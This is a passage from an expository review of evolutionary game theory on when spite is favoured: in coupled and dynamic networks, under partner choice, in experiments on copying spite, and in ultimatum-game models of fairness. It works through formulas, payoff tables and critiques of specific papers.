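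They checked all 2,763,739 distinct combinations of two six-member networks and starting positions for one mutant in each layer. The first layer favours spite in 81 per cent of them. Allen and colleagues found 58 per cent for networks of six, but they counted each network once and averaged over starting positions. φ is positive in about three quarters of the combinations that favour spite, so in most of them a better new opinion raises the harm needed.

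The larger examples that Bhaumik and Masuda present include cases of the less common kind. For two coupled complete networks with the starting positions they chose, the critical ratio is

−(N − 1) + [(r − 1)/c] × 2(N − 1)²/[N(2N − 3)].

With ten individuals, a cost of 1 and r equal to 2, the threshold for spite falls from 9 to about 8.05. If r is 0.5, the threshold rises to about 9.5. In a population of 100 with r equal to 2, it falls only from 99 to 98. The fraction at the end of the formula approaches 1 as the population grows, so the opinion layer never shifts the threshold by much more than (r − 1)/c, while N − 1 grows without limit. Spite disappears from large coupled complete networks for the same reason as in large mixed populations, and coupling does little to delay this.

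The effect is also small in a network of academic ties among 29 Australian schoolchildren. Without coupling, the network's critical ratio is −89.5, so spite would have to do about three times as much harm to be favoured as it would under full mixing. Raising or lowering r by 1 shifts the ratio by 3.64, or about 4 per cent. The direction of the shift depends on whether opinions spread by death-birth or birth-death updating.

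Coupling can favour a costly act even in complete bipartite networks, where t₁ equals t₃ and neither help nor harm affects competition. In an example with ten individuals, Bhaumik and Masuda found that selection favours the act once r exceeds about 10.5, whether the act helps or harms its recipient. The act spreads because it happens to accompany a successful opinion.

### Games that change with play

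The game may change while the network stays fixed. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* considers both random changes and changes that depend on what the players do. Under its main standard, which differs slightly from the one used so far, selection favours a strategy if a single mutant takes over more often than a neutral mutant would.

Random changes in the size of the benefit do not affect the sign, because only the average matters. An act that does 5 units of harm in half of the rounds and 15 in the other half is equivalent to one that always does 10.

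Changing the type of game can reverse the ratio's sign. In the *snowdrift game*, one player's effort benefits both, as when one of two drivers clears a road that is blocked for both. If b is negative, the act harms the actor as much as its partner, so the actor gains no relative advantage. If players in a complete network of ten face the donation game in 90 per cent of rounds and the snowdrift game in the rest, the paper's formula gives a threshold for spite of about 24, up from 9. If the donation game makes up less than 84 per cent of rounds, the ratio is positive and spite cannot succeed. Wheels of up to eight individuals, which have a negative ratio in the donation game, follow the same pattern. Larger wheels start with a positive ratio, and adding the snowdrift game only lowers it.

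The game can also change with the players' actions. In one version, two cooperators who meet move to a more valuable donation game with benefit b₁, while any other pair plays for a smaller benefit b₂. In networks that already favour cooperation, this lowers the threshold for cooperation. For two large stars with linked hubs, the threshold falls from 2.5 to 1.92 when b₁ − b₂ equals the cost.

For a complete network, the paper gives a critical value of

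b₁/c = −(N − 1) + [(N + 1)/3] × (b₁ − b₂)/c.

This becomes positive once the difference between the benefits exceeds roughly three times the cost, and the paper concludes that cooperation can then evolve. That is correct, but the paper's own formula for the fixation probability requires b₁ to be *below* the critical value. In a population of ten with a difference of 4 and a cost of 1, the critical value is about 5.7, so selection favours cooperation when the benefits are 5 and 1 but opposes it when they are 7 and 3. A larger benefit to defectors still helps an individual's competitors, as in Forber and Smead's paradox, and only the extra benefit that cooperators give each other favours cooperation.

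The same formula shows that a changing game can make spite much easier. Suppose that spiteful individuals pay c in every meeting but do no harm to one another, so that b₁ is 0 and b₂ is −h. Spite is then favoured when

h > 3c(N − 1)/(N + 1).

In a population of ten, the harm must exceed about 2.5 times the cost instead of 9 times. In a very large population, it must exceed 3 times the cost, whereas indiscriminate spite would fail at any fixed ratio of harm to cost.

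## Networks built by partner choice

In the alternating networks of the previous section, links changed regardless of how anyone behaved. People and many animals instead choose whom to approach, and tend to return to partners who treated them well. Fulker, Forber and colleagues (2021), in *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks*, found that partner choice can allow spite to take over a population. In many models of the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, partner choice helps cooperation, because individuals can leave partners who harm them.

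### Visiting, playing, learning and copying

The simulated individuals, or agents, play the Prisoner's Delight. Fulker and colleagues scale the payoffs so that h + c = 1, where h is the harm, which they write as b.

| | Partner is social | Partner is spiteful |
|---|---|---|
| **Social** | 1 | c |
| **Spiteful** | h | 0 |

Each agent is either social or spiteful towards everyone. A round has four steps:

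1. Every agent chooses another agent to visit. It has a weight for each possible host, and the higher the weight, the more likely it is to choose that host. One time in a hundred it chooses at random.
2. Visitor and host play the game. Each agent makes one visit per round but can receive any number of visitors.
3. The visitor adds its payoff to its weight for that host. All weights also shrink by 1 per cent, so old experience fades.
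4. Each agent has a 1 per cent chance of reconsidering its strategy. If it does, it picks another agent, most likely one it often interacts with, and copies that agent's strategy if the agent had a higher average payoff per interaction in that round. One time in a hundred it adopts a random strategy instead.

The third step is a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which actions that brought high rewards become more likely, and it works quickly here. In a population of 50, an agent starts with a 2 per cent chance of visiting any given host. After one visit between two social agents, the visitor's chance of returning is about 12 per cent. If the host is spiteful and the harm is ten times the cost, the chance rises only to 3 per cent.

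The main simulations had 50 agents, half of them spiteful at the start, and lasted a million rounds. Fulker and colleagues averaged the results over 200 runs and tried harms of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 times the cost.

### Why social agents suffer most of the harm

Both types of visitor gain more from a social host than from a spiteful one. A social visitor gets 1 instead of c, and a spiteful visitor gets h instead of 0. Both types therefore learn to visit social agents. Spiteful agents return to these hosts because they gain more there, and the harm they do is a side effect. Social agents learn to stop visiting spiteful ones, but they cannot turn a spiteful visitor away.

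Suppose that half of the agents are spiteful and that everyone has learned to visit only social hosts. In an average round, a social agent visits one social host and receives one social and one spiteful visitor, so its average payoff is (2 + c)/3. A spiteful agent has no visitors, so it interacts only with the social host it visits, and its payoff is h. If the harm is ten times the cost, the spiteful agent averages 0.91 and the social agent 0.70. With random visits, the spiteful agent would average 0.46 and the social agent 0.54, so learning gives spiteful agents the higher payoff.

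Agents visit each other at random at first. Social agents then gain visitors and become a tightly connected core, while spiteful agents form a periphery that few others visit. The spiteful strategy spreads from the periphery into the core because social agents compare themselves with spiteful visitors that are doing better. Once no social agents remain, no host is worth returning to, so the learned preferences fade and visits become random again.

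Every population ended up entirely social or entirely spiteful, apart from occasional random changes of strategy. Spite won over a range of population sizes and imitation rates when the harm was large enough relative to the cost. The harms tested were at most 10 times the cost, whereas spite in a fully mixed population of 50 would require a harm more than 49 times the cost.

Fulker and colleagues also found that spite could reliably take over starting from a single spiteful agent. This could happen even if each new spiteful agent were unlikely to succeed, because spite has many chances to get started. At the stated error rates, a population of 50 produces an agent with the opposite strategy about once every 400 rounds, or some 2,500 times in a million rounds.

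### The condition for invasion

Fulker and colleagues simplified the model to derive a condition under which spite spreads. In the simplified version, each agent visits the host that would give it the highest payoff, choosing at random if several tie. It then compares its average payoff with those of its partners.

Consider one spiteful agent in a social population. It visits a social host, receives no visitors and gets h. The host gets c from this visit and 1 from its own visit to another social agent. It also receives one other social visitor on average, which gives it another 1. Its average payoff is (c + 2)/3, so the spiteful agent does better when h > (c + 2)/3, or

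3h − c > 2.

Because h + c = 1, the 2 on the right equals 2h + 2c, and the condition becomes

h > 3c.

Spite should therefore spread when the harm is more than three times the cost, because a host has three interactions on average and only one is harmful. A host with no other visitors has two interactions and falls behind its spiteful visitor when the harm exceeds twice the cost. With two other visitors, it has four interactions and the threshold rises to four times the cost. Popular hosts are harder to convert to spite because their good interactions dilute the harm.

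Spite becomes easier to sustain as it spreads, because each host receives more spiteful visitors. Under Fulker and colleagues' general formula, the threshold for a host with at least one spiteful visitor is about twice the cost when half of a population of 50 is spiteful. A lone social agent in a spiteful population would have only spiteful partners and would average c, while its visitors would get h, so it would do worse than they do whenever the harm h exceeds the cost c.

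The first spiteful agent does better than its host but worse than most of the population. In a population of 50 with a harm of ten times the cost, it gets 0.91, while the 48 social agents it does not visit get 1 each. If everyone competed with everyone else, spite would start to decline. It spreads in this model because agents compare themselves mainly with their partners, and the spiteful agent's only partner is the host it harms.

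Local comparison therefore plays the same role as local competition in the divided populations described earlier. *Spite and the scale of competition* (2004) identified local competition as an unstated assumption in many earlier models that favoured spite. Fulker and colleagues state their imitation rule explicitly, but it has a similar effect.

### Does this refute the r > c/h rule?

Under the rule introduced at the start, spite spreads when negative assortment, r, exceeds c/h. Fulker and colleagues conclude that this rule "does not generalize" to networks that agents build themselves. They base this on each agent's assortment, which they calculate as the share of its interactions that are with its own type minus that type's share of the population.

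Social agents have positive values on this measure and spiteful agents have negative ones. The population average stays close to zero. Fulker and colleagues equate the usual condition for spite with an average below −c/h, but found that spite could take over while the average was above this level.

The half-and-half example shows how this can happen. Social agents make up half the population but two thirds of a social agent's interactions, so a social agent's value is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. A spiteful agent never interacts with another spiteful agent, so its value is 0 − 1/2 = −1/2. The average over all agents is −1/6. If the harm is four times the cost, −c/h is −1/4, which is below the average, so by this standard spite should fail. Yet spiteful agents do better, averaging 0.80 compared with 0.73 for social agents.

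The rule gives the right answer if r is the difference between the two types' exposure to spite. A third of a social agent's interactions are with spiteful partners, and none of a spiteful agent's are, so r is 1/3. This exceeds 1/4, and spite has the advantage. The rule has to work when r is measured this way, because the average payoffs are

social: 1 − h × (share of interactions with spiteful partners)

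spiteful: 1 − c − h × (share of interactions with spiteful partners).

Spiteful individuals have the higher average payoff exactly when the difference between the shares exceeds c/h, whatever process produced the interactions. *Positive and negative selective assortment* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Hauert, 2025) uses the same difference, with the opposite sign, as an *index of assortativity*.

The population average used by Fulker and colleagues equals −r only when one strategy is very rare, and −r/2 when the two are equally common. The correct benchmark in the example is therefore −1/8, not −1/4, and the actual value of −1/6 is below it, as it should be when spite has the advantage.

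When spite is rare, the rule's result depends on which agents it is applied to. With one spiteful agent in a population of 50, the agent that may copy it is its host, and a third of the host's interactions are with a spiteful partner. Applied to these two agents, which compare payoffs, the rule gives h > 3c, the same as the invasion condition. Applied to the whole population, it would require a harm of more than 99 times the cost, because only one in 99 of the social agents' interactions is with the spiteful agent. The population average is slightly positive, at about 0.013, because nearly all agents are social and interact only with one another. The whole-population result is correct for average payoffs, since the spiteful agent earns less than the average social agent.

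A single population average is therefore the wrong measure in this model, but the r > c/h rule still holds as long as r describes the agents being compared. A short companion article by Fulker and colleagues, also titled *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks*, compares this to epidemics, where the average number of people each infected person infects does not always predict whether a disease will spread through a complex network.

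With perfect learning, spiteful agents do better than the average social agent across the population once they make up more than 2c/(c + h) of it, or 18 per cent if the harm is ten times the cost. Below that share, spite depends on victims comparing themselves with the agents who harm them. The main simulations started with half of the agents spiteful, which is above the threshold whenever the harm is more than three times the cost. In those cases, spiteful agents would get ahead as long as agents had enough time to learn whom to visit.

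Izquierdo and colleagues also explain how one type can have positive assortment while the other has negative assortment. If all individuals have the same number of interactions, every meeting between the two types counts equally for both, and their assortment must have the same sign. In the half-and-half example, social agents have three times as many interactions as spiteful agents, so each mixed meeting counts for a third of a social agent's average payoff but all of a spiteful agent's.

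### Average and total payoffs

Averaging payoffs also leaves out the main benefit of being popular. In the half-and-half example, a social agent earns a total of 2 + c per round, while a spiteful agent earns h. When Fulker and colleagues let agents copy those with higher total payoffs, spite rapidly died out and every population became social. They report the opposite effect for cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

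The result for total payoffs depends on the payoff table, in which a host gains c even from a spiteful visitor, so more visits always raise its total. If a harmful visit left the host worse off than no visit, as a theft or a fight might, a popular host could end the round with a lower total than the agents that harmed it.

*Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks* (Russell, Nugent and Bara, 2026) presents a model of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which the results depend heavily on how payoffs are counted. Agents can cooperate to any degree between 0 and 1, and the strength of a link is the average of the two agents' levels of cooperation. A link has strength 1 between two full cooperators and 1/2 between a cooperator and a defector, and two defectors have no link. Links adjust much faster than strategies, and agents move more readily towards the strategies of partners with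 higher total payoffs.

In a simulation of 11 agents where the benefit was five times the cost, cooperation settled at a higher level than in a complete network with fixed links. Russell and colleagues calculated that, in very large populations, this advantage was negligible at low benefits and became large once the benefit exceeded about three times the cost.

If half of the agents in this network are full cooperators and half are defectors, the interactions follow the same pattern as in the half-and-half example. A third of a cooperator's interactions are with defectors, all of a defector's are with cooperators, and cooperators have three times as many interactions as defectors. Cooperators have the advantage if b > 3c when total payoffs count, while spiteful agents have the advantage if h > 3c when average payoffs count. The same contacts, produced by partner choice, can therefore favour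 either help or harm, depending on whether total or average payoffs count.

Total payoffs are the more natural measure when success means offspring, since an animal that gains from many partners can raise more young. Average payoffs make more sense if people judge a behaviour by how well a typical encounter goes. Fulker and colleagues suggest that their results could apply to any species that chooses its partners, but this requires reproduction to depend on the average payoff per interaction.

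### Forgetting, links and other update rules

Forgetting is also necessary for spite to spread. When a social agent turns spiteful, its regular visitors must unlearn their preference for it. A weight that receives no new payoffs halves in about 69 rounds at the standard forgetting rate of 1 per cent per round, and in about 690 rounds at 0.1 per cent. Agents reconsider their strategies about once every 100 rounds, so at the slower rate their visitors' preferences can be several changes of strategy out of date. Fulker and colleagues found that spite did not become dominant at this rate, even when agents learned very quickly and the harm was large. Slow learning had less effect. With standard forgetting, spite could still take over when agents learned at a hundredth of the normal speed, although it took longer.

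Fulker and colleagues argue that spite also requires asymmetric links, in which only the visitor learns from a visit. If links were symmetric, a spiteful agent's frequent visits would also strengthen the host's preference for visiting it, so the two types could not develop separate preferences. But in Russell and colleagues' model, links are symmetric and cooperators still meet more defectors than defectors do, because a link between a cooperator and a defector keeps half its strength. The more important condition seems to be that social agents cannot refuse an unwelcome partner, since an agent that could refuse spiteful visitors would not be harmed by them.

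When Fulker and colleagues changed how strategies spread by adapting the Moran process to their model, spite still emerged often, but less regularly. One would expect this if agents compared themselves less with their immediate partners, because a rare spiteful agent does worse than the average social agent.

Izquierdo and colleagues studied a different kind of partner choice in a very large population. Each player inspects k randomly chosen candidates and, under negative assortment, picks one with a different strategy from its own if there is one. Only the player making the choice receives a relevant payoff. If a fraction x of the population is spiteful, their formulas give spite the advantage in the Prisoner's Delight when

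1 − xᵏ − (1 − x)ᵏ > c/h.

With two candidate partners, and when a spiteful act harms the recipient four times as much as the actor, spite spreads once more than about 15 per cent of the population is spiteful and settles at about 85 per cent. With ten candidates, the figures are 3 and 97 per cent. Unlike in Fulker and colleagues' model, a very rare spiteful strategy dies out.

In the Prisoner's Delight, it is hard to justify having social players seek out the partners that harm them. If both types chose social partners and only the chooser's payoff counted, a social player would always get 1 and a spiteful player would get h, so spite would fail. Spite succeeds in Fulker and colleagues' model because visits also affect the payoffs of hosts, who did not choose them.

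### Do people copy spite?

The model also assumes that agents copy spiteful behaviour when spiteful agents are doing better. In *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2024) tested whether people become more spiteful after learning that others have been spiteful. They define spite psychologically, as harming others for its own sake at a short-term loss to oneself.

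They recruited 346 people through an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants first earned points in a five-round game against a computer program. They then had one chance to change the score of an anonymous partner, who could not respond. They could spend up to 10 points, and each point raised or lowered the partner's score by 3. The harm was therefore three times the points spent, exactly the threshold in Fulker and colleagues' simplified model. The points counted towards a bonus of up to $0.60. Participants learned only afterwards that the partner did not exist.

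Before deciding, most participants read that either the majority of earlier players or the highest scorer among them had raised their partner's score, lowered it or left it alone. The researchers had invented this information. A control group received none. The seven groups had 41 to 57 members each.

Earlier experiments led Watson and colleagues to expect 10 to 40 per cent of participants to be spiteful, but only 8.4 per cent were, while 66.5 per cent helped their partner and 25.1 per cent did nothing. On average, participants spent 2.77 points on helping. The table shows how each kind of information changed this amount compared with the control group. Each range in the table has a 95 per cent probability of containing the true effect under their statistical model.

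| What participants read about others | Change in points spent on helping | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| They raised their partner's score | +0.89 | −0.81 to 2.60 |
| They left it alone | −0.35 | −2.23 to 1.35 |
| They lowered it | −0.36 | −2.20 to 1.34 |

All three ranges include zero. The clearest result is that people who read about help were more generous than people who read about harm, by 1.25 points (range 0.30 to 2.35), though the second group also mostly helped. Reading about harm had almost the same estimated effect as reading that others had done nothing, so there is little sign that people copied spite itself.

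Information about the highest scorer had no detectably different effect from information about the majority, whereas agents in Fulker and colleagues' model copy only those who are doing better. But the description of the highest scorer was ambiguous, and the score came from the first game, so participants had no reason to think that harming others had made anyone successful. They also had no repeated contact with spiteful people and could not choose their partners. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether spite spreads by example, but a weak test of whether it spreads when it appears to benefit the spiteful person.

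Some participants may have harmed their partner by mistake. Of the 16 spiteful participants who later answered a question about what they had done, only nine correctly said that they had lowered their partner's score. Another 13 did not answer. Confusion or embarrassment could explain the wrong and missing answers, but if some participants were confused, the true rate of spite was lower than 8.4 per cent. However, calling the other player a "partner" and starting with a game that involved trust may have encouraged generosity.

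There is better evidence that people copy successful behaviour. Watson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which participants who could see others' payoffs seemed to copy the more successful ones and became less altruistic. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* describes a laboratory experiment in which people played a social dilemma on networks that gave them different degrees of control over their ties. Both cooperative and selfish behaviour spread in relatively fixed networks, but only selfish behaviour spread in more dynamic ones. This fits Fulker and colleagues' finding that freedom to choose partners does not always favour the social strategy. However, selfishness in a social dilemma benefits the person who adopts it, whereas someone who copies spite in the Prisoner's Delight gives up c in every interaction.

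## Spite and fairness in the ultimatum game

In the games considered so far, a spiteful individual does the same harm to every partner it targets. In the ultimatum game, the harm depends on how much the partner tried to keep, so spite hurts greedy individuals most and can allow fair ones to persist.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither player gets anything. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, and a proposer who expects this should offer as little as possible. However, *Strategy intervention for the evolution of fairness* (Zhang and Fu, 2018) reports that in nearly all experiments responders usually refuse offers below 30 per cent of the sum, and that the most common offer is half. *Models of the evolution of fairness in the ultimatum game* (Debove,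 Baumard and André, 2016) reviews 36 models of how such behaviour could have evolved and finds no consensus.

### Four strategies

Forber and Smead (2014), in *The evolution of fairness through spite*, use a reduced version of the game. The proposer either offers half or demands a larger share d. The responder either accepts anything or refuses unfair offers. This gives four strategies:

- *Unfair* individuals offer little and accept anything.
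- *Spiteful* individuals offer little and refuse little.
- *Lenient* individuals offer half and accept anything.
- *Strict* individuals offer half and refuse less than half.

Each pair plays twice, swapping roles after the first game. The table gives the row player's total when an unfair proposer demands 0.9 of a sum of 1.

| | Unfair | Spiteful | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unfair** | 1 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
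| **Spiteful** | 0.9 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| **Lenient** | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| **Strict** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

A responder who refuses an unfair offer gives up 0.1 and deprives the proposer of 0.9, so the cost c is 0.1 and the harm h is 0.9. Strict individuals refuse unfair offers but make fair ones themselves. Forber and Smead call individuals spiteful if they both make unfair offers and refuse them, because they leave every partner with the lowest payoff that partner can get from anyone, often at a cost to themselves. Between unfair and spiteful individuals, the game is exactly the Prisoner's Delight, with a harm nine times the cost. But only the refusals are spiteful. As proposers, spiteful individuals are greedy, and they earn 1.4 from a lenient partner, just as unfair individuals do.

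### How spite removes the unfair outcome

Forber and Smead simulated 10,000 very large populations, each starting with a random mixture of the four strategies. When individuals met at random, spite always died out. In the end, 71 per cent of the populations were entirely unfair, and the other 29 per cent were a mixture of lenient and strict individuals, who all make fair offers.

They then added negative assortment, which can come from small populations or partner choice, among other sources. By the rule given at the start, spite can invade an unfair population when the strength of this assortment, r, exceeds c/h, which here is

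(1 − d)/d = 0.1/0.9 = 1/9.

The table shows how the populations ended up.

| Assortment r | All unfair | Lenient and strict | Spiteful and lenient | Average share of fair offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 29% | 0% | 29% |
| 0.05 | 71% | 29% | 0% | 29% |
| 0.10 | 59% | 27% | 14% | 34% |
| 0.15 | 0% | 27% | 73% | 61% |
| 0.20 | 0% | 26% | 74% | 56% |
| 0.30 | 0% | 24% | 76% | 44% |

Once r passes 1/9, no population ends up entirely unfair, and the share of fair offers roughly doubles. Lenient individuals benefit because spite brings no relative advantage against a fair offer. A responder who refuses half of the sum loses as much as the proposer does.

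Spiteful and lenient individuals can coexist because each type does well when the other is common. A spiteful individual gets 1.4 from a lenient partner but nothing from another spiteful one, while a lenient individual gets at least 0.6 from either. With d at 0.9, the spiteful share of the mixture settles at

0.4(1 + r)/(1 − r).

An unfair individual entering this mixture would gain 0.1 by accepting the low offers that spiteful individuals refuse. But with assortment, spiteful individuals meet each other less often and lenient partners more often, and each meeting with a lenient partner is worth 1.4. The mixture therefore resists unfair individuals when 1.4r exceeds 0.1, or r exceeds 1/14. When r is between 1/14 and 1/9, both the mixture and the unfair population are stable, so the outcome depends on the starting point. Strict individuals cannot enter the mixture either, because they lose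 0.1 every time they refuse a spiteful individual's offer.

The formula also explains why fair offers become less common again at higher values of r. The spiteful share of the mixture rises from 54 per cent at r = 0.15 to 74 per cent at r = 0.30 and 100 per cent at r = 3/7.

Conditions that favour spite can therefore raise the share of fair offers, but they also lead to refusals, which leave everyone with less. Responders accept every offer in an entirely unfair population and in one where everyone offers half. By Forber and Smead's formulas, responders in the spiteful and lenient mixture refuse about a quarter of all offers at r = 0.15 and nearly two fifths at r = 0.30. The average payoff at r = 0.15 is about 0.76, compared with 1 in an entirely unfair population, where individuals take turns exploiting each other and come out even.

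### Why positive assortment changes little

Positive assortment usually helps cooperation, but it has almost no effect here. When Forber and Smead raised the probability of meeting one's own type from 0 to 0.3, the share of populations that ended up unfair rose from 71 to 72 per cent. When two unfair individuals meet, each gets 0.9 in one role and 0.1 in the other, for a total of 1. Two strict individuals also get 1 each. Meeting their own type more often therefore gives fair individuals no advantage over unfair ones.

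Forber and Smead contrast this with the Nash demand game, in which both players state their demands at the same time and get nothing if the demands add up to more than the whole. Two greedy players therefore get nothing, so positive assortment does help fair division in this game.

The result also relies on individuals playing both roles. Suzuki, Okamoto and Arita (2015), in *Emergent Dynamics of Fairness in the Spatial Coevolution of Proposer and Responder*, modelled proposers and responders as two separate species on a grid. When selection was strong, local interaction favoured fairer strategies more than global interaction did. In such a model, the responder who loses to an unfair proposer belongs to the other species, so the gains and losses do not cancel within one strategy.

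### How much the result depends on the assumptions

Forber and Smead's model applies the same r to every type, however rare, which is impossible if everyone has the same number of meetings. If meetings are equal, the fire-ant threshold, c/(c + h), applies again, and spite gains on the unfair strategy only when spiteful individuals make up more than a tenth of the population. About 73 per cent of random starting mixtures are above this level, but a single spiteful mutant in an unfair population is below it unless the population is tiny.

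Forber and Smead acknowledge that a constant r does not suit every source of assortment. They consider it a good description of small populations, where r is 1/(N − 1), and suggest that it may have mattered in the small groups of early humans. But r then exceeds 1/9 only in groups of fewer than ten. Chance would have a large influence in groups that small, and their model leaves it out. Less extreme demands require even smaller groups. If unfair proposers demand 0.8 instead of 0.9, the threshold rises to 1/4 and the group must have fewer than five members.

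Mutation makes spite more important for fairness. In further simulations, one in a thousand offspring adopted a random strategy. Fair populations no longer lasted, because strict individuals lose 0.1 whenever they refuse a mutant's unfair offer, so lenient individuals gradually replace them. With random meetings, unfair individuals can invade once more than five ninths of a fair population is lenient. At r = 0.05, every population became almost entirely unfair, with about 0.1 per cent fair offers. At r = 0.15, every population ended up as the spiteful and lenient mixture, with 47 per cent fair offers.

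Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, warn that mutation can itself produce apparent fairness. They found that two well-known models owed their results mainly to mutants whose offers came from the whole possible range. Such mutants are on average more generous than a selfish population, so they raise offers. Forber and Smead also choose mutants evenly from all strategies, but this cannot explain the 47 per cent, because the same mutation rate produced almost no fair offers when assortment was low. The pattern of mutation still matters, since they found that a mostly strict population can persist if lenient individuals become strict much more often than other mutations occur.

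Akdeniz and van Veelen also reject models in which refusing never benefits the responder. Those models predict that the lowest acceptance thresholds should be the most common, but in experiments they are not. Responders can benefit from refusing under negative assortment, but Forber and Smead's model has only two thresholds, so it cannot be compared with the range of thresholds that people report.

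Zhang and Fu found that spite can help fairness even without negative assortment. They studied finite populations under weak selection, where mutation keeps all strategies about equally common. The unfair row of the payoff table adds up to 2.9 without the spiteful column, and the strict row to 2.5. Including that column brings both totals to 3, because strict individuals get 0.5 from a spiteful partner and unfair ones get only 0.1. Spiteful individuals thus remove the unfair strategy's advantage over the strict one.

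In an extended version with seven strategies in four categories, Zhang and Fu found that spite was the least common category in populations of 80 and 660, but not always in populations of 20. Frequent movement between groups increased spite and reduced fairness. This fits the earlier result that spite evolves more easily when individuals interact within their group but their young settle elsewhere.

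### Who refuses unfair offers?

Spiteful and strict individuals both refuse unfair offers, so a refusal does not show which type the responder is. Forber and Smead argue that strict individuals in a fair population are punishing violations of an expectation that offers will be fair. In the mixture of spiteful and lenient individuals, unfair offers are too common for anyone to expect fair ones, and the spiteful individuals who refuse unfair offers also make them.

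Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues (2014), in *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game*, distinguished fair-minded from spiteful responders by having the same people also play a *dictator game*, in which the recipient cannot refuse. A person who wants fairness should share equally as a dictator and refuse unequal offers as a responder. A spiteful person should also refuse unequal offers but give nothing as a dictator. A person who only wants money should give nothing as a dictator and accept any positive offer as a responder.

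The participants, 754 adults from one city and 623 university students, divided €20 in each game and had to say in advance which offers they would refuse.

| | City adults | Students |
|---|---|---|
| **Would refuse anything below half** | 45% | 19% |
| **Of these, gave half as dictators** | 70% | 72% |
| **Of these, gave nothing as dictators** | 17% | 15% |

Both fair and spiteful responders therefore exist, as they do among people who punish others in public goods games, but the fair ones were over four times as common. In Forber and Smead's mixture of spiteful and lenient players, everyone who refuses an unfair offer is spiteful. The model shows that spite could have helped fair offers to spread, but it does not describe how most of these participants behaved. Brañas-Garza and colleagues caution that the proportions may differ greatly between societies.

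In Live Science's *Fairness May Have Roots in Spite, Study Finds*, Forber suggests that fairness may have first evolved as a way of handling antisocial individuals, not as a solution to problems of cooperation. In the model, lenient individuals handle them by making fair offers, which they have no reason to refuse, and by accepting whatever they offer.

### Prejudice instead of assortment

A group at the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur has since published two models that connect spite with the ultimatum game in other ways. Neither has spatial structure or a contact network.

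The first, *Prejudice driven spite*, appeared in October 2025. Individuals meet at random, and each of the four strategies has a prejudiced and an unprejudiced version. A demand is the least that a responder will accept. In the main example, the basic offers and demands are either 0.1 or 0.5. When two prejudiced individuals meet, each raises a low offer and lowers a high demand by an amount e, which measures the strength of prejudice. When a prejudiced individual meets an unprejudiced one, it lowers its offer and raises its demand by e, within the limits of 0.1 and 0.5.

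Two prejudiced spiteful individuals therefore offer each other 0.1 + e and demand 0.5 − e. If e is below 0.2, the offers are too low and both get nothing. If e is 0.2 or more, they accept each other's offers and get 1 each over the two roles. They still make low offers to unprejudiced partners and refuse low offers from them. In a population of 100 under strong selection, spiteful strategies were almost absent at e = 0.15 but made up about half the population at e = 0.25. The change is sudden because responders either accept or refuse an offer, so payoffs jump at e = 0.2.

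Above the threshold, prejudice turns ordinary spite into a form of the conditional spite that Smead and Forber studied, which spares its own kind. Like that strategy, prejudiced spite has difficulty spreading when it is rare. Under the model's payoffs, it increases relative to unprejudiced unfairness in a large population only once it makes up more than a tenth of the two types combined. Spite no longer rose sharply when the researchers removed the favouritism towards one's own kind but kept the hostility towards outsiders.

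This form of spite does not promote fairness. Above the threshold, spiteful and unfair strategies both became more common as the population grew, while fair ones became rarer. Prejudiced spiteful and prejudiced unfair individuals do equally well with each other, so selection does not favour one over the other.

However, the share of spiteful strategies overstates the amount of harm. By this point, nearly everyone in a population of 100 is prejudiced, and at e = 0.25 prejudiced individuals offer each other at least 0.35 and accept these offers. Only the few unprejudiced individuals who arise by mutation still face spiteful refusals. The model therefore explains how a readiness to harm outsiders can spread without assortment, although few outsiders remain once it has spread.

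### Refusals that let a resource recover

In the second model, from July 2026, refusing an offer also protects the resource being divided. In *Stochastic ultimatum game* (Patra, Mandal and Chakraborty, 2026), an owner repeatedly bargains with a harvester over a renewable resource, and the owner is always the proposer. If they agree, they harvest and share part of the resource, which depletes it; otherwise, they leave it alone. A depleted resource yields less than a full one, and each player's behaviour can depend on the state of the resource and the other player's most recent action.

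The outcome depends on how quickly the resource grows. A fast-growing resource recovers even if the players keep harvesting it, and in that case fairness was common and spite was rare. A slow-growing resource recovers only after a failed deal. When it was depleted, the most common behaviour was a low offer followed by a refusal, which Patra and colleagues call spite. These refusals let the resource recover, repeated bargaining then led to fair deals, and those deals depleted it again. In populations of 100 owners and 100 harvesters who nearly always met again, this combination of fair deals when the resource had recovered and refusals when it was depleted occurred about a quarter of the time.

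Spite supports fairness in this cycle by restoring the conditions for fair deals, but more spite does not mean more fairness overall. When the resource grew slowly and populations were large, changing the chance that players would meet again moved spite and fairness in opposite directions. Fairness was also more reliable when the resource grew quickly and could recover without refusals.

These refusals are doubtful examples of spite in the evolutionary sense, which counts effects over a whole lifetime. Two players who alternate between splitting a full resource equally and refusing get an average of 0.25 each per round. If they instead split a depleted resource equally every round, each gets half of its yield. Refusing therefore leaves both players better off in the long run whenever a depleted resource yields less than half as much as a full one. In Hamilton's table this is mutual benefit,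 like leaving a field fallow, even though both players get nothing in the round when one refuses.

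## Punishment of cooperators on a lattice

A responder who refuses an unfair offer harms someone greedy. In many other games, a player can give up some of its payoff to harm anyone it meets, including partners who have just helped it. Game theorists call this *costly punishment*, or *antisocial punishment* when the target is a cooperator. As with spite, the punisher loses c and the target loses h.

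Most theorists who studied costly punishment wanted to explain cooperation. Punishing defectors makes defection less profitable, but a cooperator who leaves the punishing to others gets the benefit and avoids the cost c. This is *second-order free-riding*. Models in which individuals play and compete only with their neighbours seemed to solve the problems of both defection and second-order free-riding, so that punishment and cooperation could evolve together. These models usually assumed that only defectors could be punished.

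### Why it can pay to punish a rival

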